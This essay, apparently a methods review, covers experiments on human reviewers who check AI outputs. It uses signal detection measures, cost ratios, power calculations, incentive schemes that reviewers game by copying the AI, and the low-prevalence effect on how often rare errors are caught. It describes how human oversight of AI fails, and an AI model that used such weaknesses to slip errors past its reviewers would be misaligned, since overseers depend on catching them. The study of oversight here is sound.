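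For the control group, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is about 1.53 and c about 0.51. For the treated group, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.211) is −0.80, so d' is about 1.48 and c about 0.06. Sensitivity barely changed, so the treated reviewers were no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion dropped almost to zero, which means they needed less evidence before objecting. As a result, they caught three more errors but also raised 20 more false alarms.

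(A real experimenter couldn't draw this conclusion from 200 outputs per group. Even if every decision were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d' would run from about −0.9 to 0.8. The example assumes that the same rates came from many more decisions.)

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift like this in an experiment with 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words. Participants who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than participants without AI. Accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift.

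Readers need to check what counts as a hit before comparing values of c across papers. For Benk and Miller, a hit is spotting a theme that is present. For Berger and colleagues, it is accepting correct advice, which reverses the coding used above. When people in their datasets disagreed with the AI, they followed it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d' of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, meaning people were reluctant to take advice. Counting objections to wrong advice as hits leaves d' unchanged but makes c −0.63, meaning people were quick to object.

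Langer and colleagues also apply the theory to unfair outputs, where the experimenter has to choose a standard of fairness before scoring reviewers' judgments. Suppose a hiring AI selects a larger share of the men who apply than of the women, but treats equally qualified applicants alike. A reviewer who objects has detected an error if the standard is equal selection rates, but has raised a false alarm if the standard is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

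### Calculating d' from a handful of errors

A reviewer who flags all four wrong outputs she sees has a detection rate of 100%, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of detections and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and to do the same with false alarms and correct outputs. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With the correction, four out of four becomes 90% and twenty out of twenty becomes 98%. Two perfect reviewers can therefore get different scores because one saw more errors, so both groups in an experiment should see the same number of errors.

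Pooling everybody's decisions to avoid the problem, and calculating a single d' for the group, makes the group look less skilled if its members have different thresholds. Take two reviewers who both have a d' of 2, one cautious (c = 1) and one quick to object (c = −1). The cautious one detects 50% of errors with 2% false alarms, and the other detects 98% with 50% false alarms. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d' of only 1.28. A treatment that made some people more cautious and others less so would seem to reduce sensitivity even if nobody's sensitivity had changed.

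*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends multilevel models instead. These estimate a group average while allowing each person to differ from it, and someone who reviewed only four wrong outputs influences the estimate less than she would if the experimenter used her individual d' unadjusted. The usual version is a probit regression in which the outcome is whether the reviewer objected. The coefficient on whether the AI was wrong is d', and the coefficient on the interaction between that variable and the treatment is the treatment's effect on d'.

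### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

A drop in the criterion can still be worthwhile. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines signal detection with economics by assigning a positive or negative value to each of the four outcomes. In the example, the treatment prevents three missed errors but adds 20 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 20/3, or about 6.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

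By the same arithmetic, the organisation should review outputs only if a missed error does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, because accepting everything leaves all 20 errors in place but causes no false alarms. The control group's review is best when the ratio is between 1.5 and 6.7, and the treated group's is best between 6.7 and about 28. Above that, the organisation would do better to object to every output. These figures leave out the reviewers' time, which can differ between treatments. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received one.

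The break-even point also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 5% of outputs were wrong, a missed error would have to be about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm for the treatment to break even. At a 50% error rate, it would have to be only 0.74 times as harmful. Researchers who oversample errors and then compare final accuracy can therefore recommend a rule that would do harm at the AI's real error rate.

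For a single output, the reviewer should object when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + k), where k is the cost of a missed error measured in false alarms. That chance is 50% if the two are equally bad and 13% if k is 6.7. If e is the AI's error rate, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − e)/(e × k)] / d'

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion (c) for a 10% error rate and the control group's d' of 1.53 is 1.43. Reviewers using it would catch only about 25% of the errors but wrongly flag just 1.4% of correct outputs. In a true-or-false task, their final accuracy would be 91%, slightly above the AI's. The control reviewers were equally skilled but finished at 87%, below the AI.

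An experimenter who pays the same amount for every right answer sets k to 1 in a task of this kind, however much harm a missed error would do in a hospital. She should get the real ratio from the organisation before she sees the results, because otherwise she could choose the ratio that favours the rule she prefers.

### Recording the reviewer's own answer first

To know whether the AI misled a reviewer, the experimenter has to know what the reviewer would have answered without it. Most researchers ask for the reviewer's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let the reviewer revise. Raees and Papangelis found this sequential procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments.

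*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how researchers can measure reliance when a reviewer's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right. Switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one is overreliance, and keeping a wrong answer when the AI's is right is underreliance. When a reviewer's first answer matches the AI's, her final answer can't be used to measure reliance, which can exclude a lot of data. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people's own answers were right in a little over half of the cases where the AI was wrong. At that rate, a participant who sees four AI errors would have only about two chances to show overreliance.

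Asking for a first answer also changes the review. The reviewer has to do the task herself, so she may notice errors she would have missed in a quick check. She may also stick to her answer because she has committed to it. If so, people might follow correct advice more than 34% of the time in a workplace where the AI's answer comes first. An organisation might also want to test the effect of committing to an answer first, which an experiment can't measure if it requires this in every group.

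She can avoid this by having a separate, randomly chosen group answer the same items without AI. This measures how accurate people are on their own without changing the review. If 10% of unaided people give a particular wrong answer and 35% give it after seeing it from the AI, the AI's influence is the difference of 25 percentage points. But she can't tell which reviewers the AI misled.

### Paying for honest confidence reports

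A reviewer may accept an output whether they think the chance that it is wrong is 5% or 30%. To see the difference, the experimenter has to ask for the probability and use what economists call an incentive-compatible payment, which makes it in the reviewer's interest to answer truthfully.

Paying £1 minus the gap between the reported probability of an error and the outcome rewards exaggeration. The outcome counts as 1 if the AI was wrong and 0 if it was right. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of an error expects 58p if she reports 70% and 70p if she reports 100%. Subtracting the square of the gap instead gives the honest report the highest expected payment. She then expects 79p from reporting 70%, 75p from reporting 50% and 70p from reporting 100%. The incentive is weak near the honest report, though, since reporting 60% lowers her expected payment by only a penny.

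The squared rule also assumes that the participant cares only about her average payment. A cautious participant may report something closer to 50% to make her earnings less variable. The experimenter can avoid this by offering a single prize and drawing a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is below her report, she wins the prize if the AI was wrong. If it is above, she wins with a percentage chance equal to the number. However cautious she is, she has the best chance of winning if she reports what she believes. For example, suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI was wrong but reports 50%. If the number is 60, she has a 60% chance of the prize, whereas an honest report would have given her 70%.

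Few participants will work this out themselves, so experimenters often just tell them that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. If experimenters pay for both the report and the accept-or-reject decision, participants can use one to hedge against losing on the other. Paying for only one of the two, chosen at random, removes most of the incentive to hedge.

With these reports, the experimenter can compare two groups at the same false-alarm rate. She can count every report above 50% as an objection, then every report above 40%, and so on, calculating the detection and false-alarm rates at each cut-off. If the treated group detects no more errors than the control group when both have 10% false alarms, its members have not become more skilled. Calibration, meaning how closely the reported probabilities match how often the AI is wrong, is not a reliable measure of this skill. A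 reviewer who reports 10% for every output is perfectly calibrated if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but her reports don't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones.

The experimenter should also decide in advance how to treat answers that don't favor either option. In a dataset where people rated videos on a slider from "not a deepfake" to "deepfake", Berger and colleagues randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint to one side. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* excludes "not sure" answers from d'. Excluding them can make reviewers look more skilled if they would have got those cases wrong.

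### How many participants are enough

Suppose an experimenter hopes that a new rule will raise the detection rate from 50% to 60%. She wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, at the usual 5% level, if the improvement is real. The number of wrong outputs that each group has to judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] / (0.6 − 0.5)²

which comes to about 385. If each participant sees one wrong output, she needs 385 people per group.

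With 40 items and a 10% error rate, each participant sees four wrong outputs. Four decisions by one person provide less information than four decisions by different people, because a careful person tends to catch several errors and a careless one tends to miss several. Dividing 385 by four would therefore give too few participants. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the experimenter has to multiply 385 by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.6, which gives 616 decisions, or 154 people per group.

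Showing each person more wrong outputs reduces the number of people she needs, but only up to a point. She needs 116 people per group with eight wrong outputs each and 93 with twenty, and no number of outputs would bring this below 77. The correlation is a guess until she runs a pilot. If it turns out to be 0.4, she will need 212 people per group instead of 154. Smaller effects take far more people to detect, and an improvement from 50% to 55% would take 625 per group.

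Groups of sixty, like those in Holstein and colleagues' experiment, have 80% power only for a rise of about 16 percentage points in the detection rate, assuming that each participant sees four wrong outputs and that the correlation between the same participant's responses is 0.2. An experiment that small could miss an improvement that most organisations would be glad to have. Showing that a rule changed sensitivity takes even more data, because d' combines the uncertainty in the detection and false-alarm rates.

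### Checking the analysis

An analyst who treats 616 decisions by 154 people as if they came from 616 people will get standard errors that are too small. If the rule has no effect, she will find a statistically significant one about 12% of the time instead of 5%. With twenty wrong outputs per person, this rises to about 37%. A reader can spot this mistake when a paper's sample size or the degrees of freedom in a test match the number of decisions rather than people.

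Whole sessions can cause the same problem. Twenty people in one room hear the same instructions and notice when others start to leave. If the experimenter assigns whole sessions to treatments, with only two sessions per treatment, she can't separate the effect of the rule from other differences between sessions, such as noise in the room. A paper likely has this problem if it reports assigning treatments by session but calculates standard errors from individuals. Similarly, if everyone sees the same four AI errors, even thousands of participants show only how the rule affects those four. A good study uses many different errors, describes them clearly, and allows for variation between them in its analysis.

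Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the main outcome, the sample size and the exclusion rules before collecting the data. Without it, a researcher can check the results after every batch of participants and stop when the results look good. Five such checks raise the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Readers should compare the registered plan with the paper. A registration dated after data collection began is a bad sign, and so is an abstract that reports only the correction rate when the plan named the detection rate as the main outcome.

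Comprehension checks are necessary, but excluding people who fail them can undo the random assignment. A complicated bonus is harder to understand than a flat fee, so more people will fail a test on it, and those who remain in the bonus group may be more attentive than those in the flat-fee group. Testing people on the general task before assigning them avoids this. For questions about the treatment itself, the experimenter can explain the rule again until everyone passes, or keep those who fail in the main analysis. Papers with this problem tend to report the failure rate only for the whole sample, or to have final groups of noticeably different sizes.

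Dropouts and later exclusions have the same effect. Suppose each group starts with 60 careful people who detect 60% of errors and 40 careless people who detect 30%, for an average of 48%. The treated group has to write a justification for every decision, which changes nobody's detection rate but leads 20 of the careless people to give up. The average among those who remain is 52.5%, so the requirement appears to have improved detection. A paper should therefore report how many people each group lost and why, and give the result for everyone assigned as far as the data allow. Benk and Miller recruited 320 people and analysed 290, but they don't report in their main text how many of the other 30 came from each group.

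When an experiment has several outcomes and treatments, some result will often look significant by chance. Six outcomes in each of four treatments make 24 tests. If the tests were independent and no treatment had any effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% threshold would be 71%. Outcomes such as detection and accuracy are related, so the true figure is lower. The simplest protection is to name one main outcome in advance. Another is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A single result at p = 0.03 among many null results is a warning sign, especially if it applies only to a subgroup such as women or fast readers.

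Benk and Miller's main finding passes this test. They compared four designs with a control group, and the three that included a recommendation lowered the criterion with p-values of 0.002 or less, well under 0.05 divided by four. Their claim about the fourth design is weaker. They conclude that people who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept a threshold similar to the control group's, because the difference was not significant. But the criterion in this design was 0.09 lower than in the control group, compared with 0.19 lower for people who received a plain recommendation. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap of 0.10 between the two designs could easily be chance. Showing that one design shifts the criterion more than another requires testing the two against each other.

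## Paying reviewers for accuracy or for independent checking

Paying reviewers the same for every right answer, whether it is their own or the AI's, gives them a reason not to check. Holstein and colleagues express this as a formula that predicts when a sensible reviewer will accept an AI's answer even though her own would probably be better. The formula also gives the bonus needed to remove that temptation, and their experiment tested two bonuses.

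### When accepting a worse answer pays

The reviewer can accept the AI's answer or solve the item herself. She earns a reward γ if the final answer is right and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. Solving also costs her effort λ, measured in money as the least she would take for the trouble. P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that hers would be. On average, accepting earns her

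P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

and solving earns her

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

She accepts when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

If the reviewer didn't mind effort, she would accept the AI's answer only when it was at least as likely to be right as her own. Her dislike of effort lowers that threshold by λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a reviewer earns 6p for a correct answer and loses nothing for a wrong one. If she solves the problem herself, she will be right 85% of the time, but avoiding that effort is worth 1p to her. Because 1p is one-sixth of the reward, she will accept an AI answer that is up to about 17 percentage points less likely to be right than her own, which means any answer with at least a 68% chance of being right. If the chance is 70%, accepting earns her 4.2p on average, while solving earns 5.1p minus 1p for the effort.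 She is 0.1p better off accepting, although the expected accuracy is 15 percentage points lower than if she had solved the problem herself.

Raising the reward to 60p would shrink the gap to less than two points. A penalty has the same effect as an equal increase in the reward, because only their sum matters. On a flat wage both are zero, and the formula gives her no reason to solve anything. (Plenty of people on flat wages do check, out of conscience or fear of the boss, but the formula leaves those motives out.)

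Now add a bonus θ that she receives only if she solves the item herself and gets it right. The rule becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The gap disappears when the bonus θ equals λ/P_H, which is about 1.2p for the reviewer who is right 85% of the time. A reviewer who is right half the time needs a bonus of 2p because she collects it less often for the same effort. If the bonus is larger than λ/P_H, people start rejecting AI answers that are better than their own.

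Closing the gap isn't always worthwhile for an employer. If a right answer is worth only 6p to the employer too, a reviewer who accepts the 70% answer saves effort worth 1p and loses 0.9p of value. The gap is harmful when mistakes harm the organisation far more than the reviewer, as they would in a hospital that paid its doctors a few pence per correct diagnosis. In the formula, checking also means redoing the whole item, but many reviewers can glance at the evidence first and then decide whether to go further.

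### Two bonuses tested on distorted photographs

Holstein and colleagues compared three pay schemes in their photograph experiment, with sixty people on each. Participants had five minutes for up to thirty images. One group earned 6p per right answer and no bonus. A second earned 3p per right answer plus a flat bonus of 3p for each image they solved themselves. The third earned 3p per right answer plus a targeted bonus of 6p, which applied only to the fifteen images where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

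The researchers chose the images using labels that six people had given each one without AI. On ten images the AI was right and people tended to be wrong, on ten the reverse was true, and on ten they did about equally well. The AI was therefore wrong on half the images, although it had been right on 67.5% of a test set.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
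| Final accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer. The third row is closest to a correction rate, since the AI was wrong on all ten of those images and people could usually do better. The targeted bonus raised that figure by about seven points, but it was slightly lower with the flat bonus than with no bonus.

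Multiplying the number of images finished by the accuracy gives roughly 16.3 right answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the flat bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted-bonus group had the highest accuracy but produced the fewest right answers in five minutes. Its participants also reported more mental effort, which may have slowed them down. A bank with a queue of loan applications might not want the targeted bonus even if it raised accuracy by a point.

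### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

Under the flat bonus, participants who agreed with the AI could double their pay by choosing to solve the image and then picking the label the AI had just suggested. They only had to remember one word after the suggestion disappeared. Some participants reported doing this. One said they would solve images even when the AI was right, "in order to receive the bonus".

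The 45.4% figure doesn't by itself prove copying, because participants who work independently will often reach the same answer as the AI. Even without a bonus, 17.3% of answers fitted the description. The flat bonus also led people to solve images they would otherwise have accepted, which would produce more matches even if everyone worked honestly.

The images that people find hard give better evidence. With no bonus, participants accepted the AI's answer on 73.4% of these images and got 81.4% right overall. Since the AI was right on all of them, participants must have been right on only about 30% of the images they solved themselves. With the flat bonus, they accepted the AI's answer on 29.7% and got 84.1% right overall, so the answers they gave as their own were right about 77% of the time. A 3p bonus can't have made people that much better at recognising the images. Most of the extra right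 answers probably came from the AI, although some people may have really seen a boat in a blurred image once the AI had suggested one.

The flat bonus was also probably too large. The researchers set it so that always solving would earn as much on average as always accepting. They assumed from earlier work that solving an image takes 20 seconds, which would allow only fifteen images in five minutes. Participants with the flat bonus solved most of their images and still finished almost 27, at about 11 seconds each. Honest solving may have taken longer than that, since copying is quick. But if it did take 11 seconds, the same calculation would give a bonus of about a tenth of the reward, instead of one equal to the reward.

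According to the formula, a capable person offered a bonus that large should never accept an answer. If she is right 85% of the time and values her effort at 1p, solving is worth 0.85 × 6p − 1p = 4.1p to her, while accepting an answer that is certain to be right is worth 3p.

### Do the results hold up?

Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus produced a statistically significant increase in final accuracy (t = 5.04, p < 0.001). Those statistics aren't plausible for a one-point difference between two groups of sixty. The reported effect size, d, is 0.087, meaning the difference is 0.087 times the standard deviation between participants. In an ordinary t-test with sixty people per group, t is d × √(60/2), or about 0.5. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 63% of the time.

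The t of 5.04 seems to come from using the sum of the participants' statistical weights as the number of participants. According to the appendix on weighting, participants finished different numbers of images, so the researchers gave more weight to those whose scores they could measure more precisely. Each person's weight was n/(p(1 − p)), where n is the number of images she finished and p is the proportion she got right. Someone who got 65% of 25 images right has a weight of about 110, so sixty people like her have a total weight of about 6,600. A d of 0.087 gives a t of 5.04 if each group contains about 6,700 people, which is close to that total. The flat bonus's apparent harm has the same problem, and its t falls from 6.01 to about 0.6 when calculated with the actual number of participants.

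The gain on images where people outperform the AI is the most interesting result for anyone designing a pay scheme, but it is not statistically significant either (d = 0.251, t ≈ 1.4, p = 0.17). The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 18. The targeted bonus may well work, but an experiment would need about 250 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of this size, and this one was too small.

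The fall in acceptance still holds under both bonuses. The ordinary t value is about 8.7 for the flat bonus (d = 1.59) and about 7.3 for the targeted bonus (d = 1.34). The rise in answers that matched the AI's under the flat bonus also holds, with a t of about 9.

How far acceptance fell is less certain, because the weights distort the averages as well as the tests. They pull each group's average towards the people whose acceptance rates were closest to 0% or 100%. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on half of 25 images has a weight of 100, while someone who accepted it on only one has a weight of about 650. The formula gives an infinite weight to anyone who always or never accepted, so the researchers gave these people 125% of the largest finite weight in their group and then capped the most extreme weights.

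This probably explains why the overall acceptance rate reported for the targeted bonus is lower than the rates for each kind of image imply. Participants accepted the AI's answer for 32.4% of images of one kind, 52.3% of another and 13.1% of the third. Each kind made up a third of the set, so the overall rate should be close to 33%, but the reported rate is 19.9%. For the flat bonus, the same calculation gives 21% instead of the reported 13.0%. With no bonus, it gives 48%, close to the reported 50.5%. Both bonuses still reduced acceptance by a lot, but probably by less than the reported overall rates suggest.

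Much of the fall also had nothing to do with overreliance, because the larger falls were on images where accepting the AI's answer was at least as good as solving the task oneself. On the images where people outperform the AI, participants accepted its wrong answer only 22.1% of the time with no bonus and 13.1% with the targeted bonus. That difference is modest but statistically significant by the usual standard (t is about 2.4). With the flat bonus the rate was 15.4%, which is not significantly different from the rate with no bonus.

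### A bonus that bought time but not accuracy

A bonus for accuracy is simpler than one for independent work, and reviewers can't earn it by pretending to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an accuracy bonus at Google DeepMind. The study used 280 sentences written by Google's Gemini model on which an AI fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of them. People recruited on Prolific judged whether the sentences were accurate. Some worked alone and others saw different amounts of the fact-checker's work.

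The bonus doubled participants' hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Those working alone were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations scored 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. The bonus also didn't help those who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts. Even with the bonus, they relied on the fact-checker too much, doing significantly worse than unassisted participants when it was wrong.

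The bonus may have helped on harder sentences. Among people working alone, accuracy on the sentences that the fact-checker got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus (p = 0.049). These participants never saw the AI's verdict, so reduced overreliance can't explain the gain. Jain and colleagues suggest that the bonus helped because these sentences were harder for people too. However, this was the only one of their eight tests of the bonus to show a significant benefit. If the gain is real, accuracy on the other sentences must have stayed flat or fallen slightly, because the overall gain was so small.

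Among the groups with AI assistance, those offered a bonus did the task a week after those without one, so something other than pay may have differed between them. The two groups working alone did the task at the same time.

The money did lead participants to spend longer on each sentence. The extra time didn't help, perhaps because the answer was hard to find or because they didn't know what to look for. Holstein and colleagues cite research on online workers which found that paying for performance raises quality only in tasks where extra effort raises it.

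The 80% threshold was also a weak incentive for many people. Someone who is right 67% of the time and rates 25 sentences in the hour, about the pace in an earlier round without a bonus, has about a 12% chance of reaching 80%. If she stops after six sentences, she needs only five right answers, and her chance rises to 36%. Someone who calculated this could expect to earn more by rating fewer sentences. Paying a small amount for every right answer avoids the problem because each one earns the same amount regardless of earlier answers.

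### Earlier evidence on pay and effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) found that people accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when they were paid more for accuracy. The 114 participants looked for the exits of difficult mazes, with an AI's suggestion beside each maze. They each earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order.

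The formula predicts this. If the effort of tracing a maze is equivalent to 1 cent, the gap is 2 percentage points at the high rate and 100 points at the low rate, where people should therefore accept everything. Effort is also more reliably useful with mazes than with fact-checking, because anyone who traces the path will discover whether it leads out, whereas a fact-checker can search for ten minutes and still be wrong.

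Two details limit what an employer can conclude from the result. Every participant experienced both pay rates, a design the researchers chose because people judge money against a reference point. The result therefore shows how people react to a fifty-fold change in pay, and someone who always earned 50 cents might be less careful. Making the check easier also seems to have had a larger effect than paying more for it. Half the participants saw the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, and the estimated effect of the drawing was more than two and a half times that of the higher pay.

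Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, likewise found that clearer instructions were a cheaper alternative to pay. Their 307 participants labelled images without any AI suggestion, so the experiment is about careful work in general. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 for accuracy. Participants were given clear labelling rules, incomplete rules or only a vague standard.

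Participants with clear rules were 14% more accurate than those with a vague standard. Those offered the £3 bonus, which added two-thirds to their basic pay, were only 3% more accurate than those who weren't. The group with both clear rules and the bonus was the most accurate, at about 87%, but also the slowest, taking 32% longer than the fastest group. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were the more cost-efficient way to improve accuracy. An employer whose reviewers miss errors should probably check whether they know what counts as an error before offering them more money.

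### Pay differs from study to study

Experiments on AI review are hard to compare when they pay people differently. *Incentive-Tuning* examined 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight did not report payment at all. Most gave no reason for the amount they chose.

The bonuses differed widely. One study paid $5 to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. Another paid 5 cents for each right answer and took away 2 cents for each wrong one. A third checked one randomly chosen answer and paid $1 if it was right. In the formula, the second scheme puts 7 cents at stake on every item. A study that pays a flat $2.50 puts nothing at stake, so its participants may accept far more wrong answers even if the AI, the task and the people are the same. A reader who compares overreliance in the two studies could mistake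 an effect of pay for an effect of the AI's design.

A few of the 97 studies varied the amount at stake, with mixed results. One found no effect on how much people trusted a model. Only five studies discussed how they explained the payment to participants. In one of these, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus and then paid everyone, which economists would count as deception.

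*Incentive-Tuning* recommends that researchers decide what behaviour they want from participants before setting the pay, pilot the scheme, and ask participants afterwards whether it motivated them. For studies of how people naturally rely on AI, it advises against paying extra for right answers when the AI is wrong, because the payment encourages the behaviour being measured. That objection doesn't apply when the pay rule is itself the treatment. The control group should then be paid the way reviewers are paid now.

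### Choosing a scheme

A sensible first step is to estimate λ and P_H in a pilot by timing people as they work without AI, scoring their answers and putting a price on their time. If people earn £12 an hour and need 15 seconds per item, their effort is worth about 5p per item. Someone who is right 80% of the time would need a bonus of just over 6p to make independent work worthwhile. This is only a starting point, because some people enjoy the task and others are eager to finish.

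A bonus for independent work costs much less than raising the reward for accuracy, but it works only if the employer can tell who has really checked. In the 6p example, a bonus of 1.2p closes the gap completely, while a reward of 50p per right answer still leaves a gap of two points. If reviewers can fake independent work as easily as they could with the photographs, paying for accuracy is safer. The employer doesn't have to know every answer to do this. She can audit a random tenth of the items and pay 60p for each right answer among them, which gives the same average reward as 6p for every item. (Cautious reviewers may dislike the gamble.)

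A reviewer who is paid for each justified objection and loses nothing for a false alarm should object to everything, so the scheme also needs a charge for false alarms. If she earns 10p for a justified objection and loses 2p for a false alarm, she should object whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 2/(10 + 2), or 17%. The employer can set the two amounts to match the costs of a missed error and a false alarm. As errors become rarer, reviewers earn these payments less often, which makes it harder to keep them attentive.

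The employer could also pay the bonus only when the reviewer's answer is right and differs from the AI's. This stops reviewers from copying the AI, but it can also give them a reason to reject answers they think are probably right. Suppose a right answer earns 3p and a right answer that differs from the AI's earns 6p. A reviewer who thinks the AI's answer has a 60% chance of being right and her own has a 35% chance expects 1.8p from agreeing and 2.1p from disagreeing, so she will override the AI.

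Holstein and colleagues cut the basic reward to pay for a bonus. Experiments that do this should ideally include a group that gets the lower reward and no bonus, to isolate the bonus's effect.

### Signs that people are gaming it

The clearest warning is a rise in independent work without a matching rise in corrected errors. With the flat bonus, reviewers accepted the AI's answers far less often, but their correction rate didn't improve on the images they were good at. A manager who tracked only how often reviewers used their own judgement would have mistaken the scheme for a success.

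The experimenter can check for copying by comparing reviewers with a separate group who work without the AI. Items that the AI gets right and unaided people get wrong are especially useful, because reviewers' success on them is hard to explain without copying. Wrong answers are useful too. People working independently often make different mistakes, so a reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have copied it.

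Response times can also show whether participants are solving the items themselves. Someone who does so should take about as long as an unaided person, so a two-second solution to a 15-second problem is suspicious. With a threshold bonus, a cluster of people who stop at the minimum number of items suggests that they have worked out how little they need to do to earn it. Some participants will say what they are doing if the experimenter asks how the payment affected their decisions, provided she has first assured them that their answer won't reduce their pay.

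## Keeping reviewers attentive when AI errors are rare

An AI that makes one mistake in a hundred outputs is hard to oversee for two reasons. People tend to miss things that seldom appear, even when they are looking for them. Reviewers also have little financial incentive to check, because those who are paid for correct answers will usually earn the money by accepting whatever the AI proposes. A stronger incentive would not necessarily make rare errors easier to notice.

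### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists call the tendency to overlook rare things the low-prevalence effect. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, where people report whether a target is present, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

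Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, meaning they needed much more evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

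Using a higher criterion when errors are rare is partly sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a d' of 2 and thinks a missed error is as bad as ten false alarms. By the formula for the best criterion, she should catch 98% of errors when half the outputs are wrong but only 44% when 1% are. If she thought a missed error was as bad as 100 false alarms, she should catch 84% even at the 1% rate. An organisation could try to convey those stakes through pay, but this may only partly work. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but target frequency had a stronger effect.

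People also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies for such misses that have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the display they haven't looked at.

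Telling people after every answer whether they were right seems to make them miss more when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people's criterion shifted further toward reporting nothing when they got this feedback, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers at work rarely get such feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate how much they would miss.

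### The human-AI contracting paradox

Reviewers who could spot every error may still not find it worthwhile to look. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, describe a "human-AI contracting paradox" in which paying someone to check an AI carefully costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational organisation might respond by delaying adoption of the better AI, dropping the review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that fails in predictable places, since reviewers could then concentrate on those.

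*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of the paradox. In its model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e). If the AI is wrong, she finds and corrects the error with probability q(e). More effort always raises q(e), but each equal increase in effort adds no more to q(e), and no less to c(e), than the one before. At full effort she catches every error. She knows p and the pay rule, and she maximises what her pay is worth to her minus c(e). The model also assumes that she never spoils a correct output and that her pay can't fall below zero.

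The final output is right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e). If she earns R for each correct output and doesn't mind risk, her best effort satisfies

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

where q′ and c′ are the slopes of q and c. The left side is what a little more effort adds to her expected pay. It shrinks with p because her effort only matters when the AI is wrong.

Suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = ½e². Then the reviewer's optimal effort is R × p. For her to catch half the errors, her effort must be 0.5, which requires R = 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and R = 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. That effort costs her only 0.125 in both cases. The employer pays much more than this because the reviewer collects the reward on nearly every output, including the ones she never looked at.

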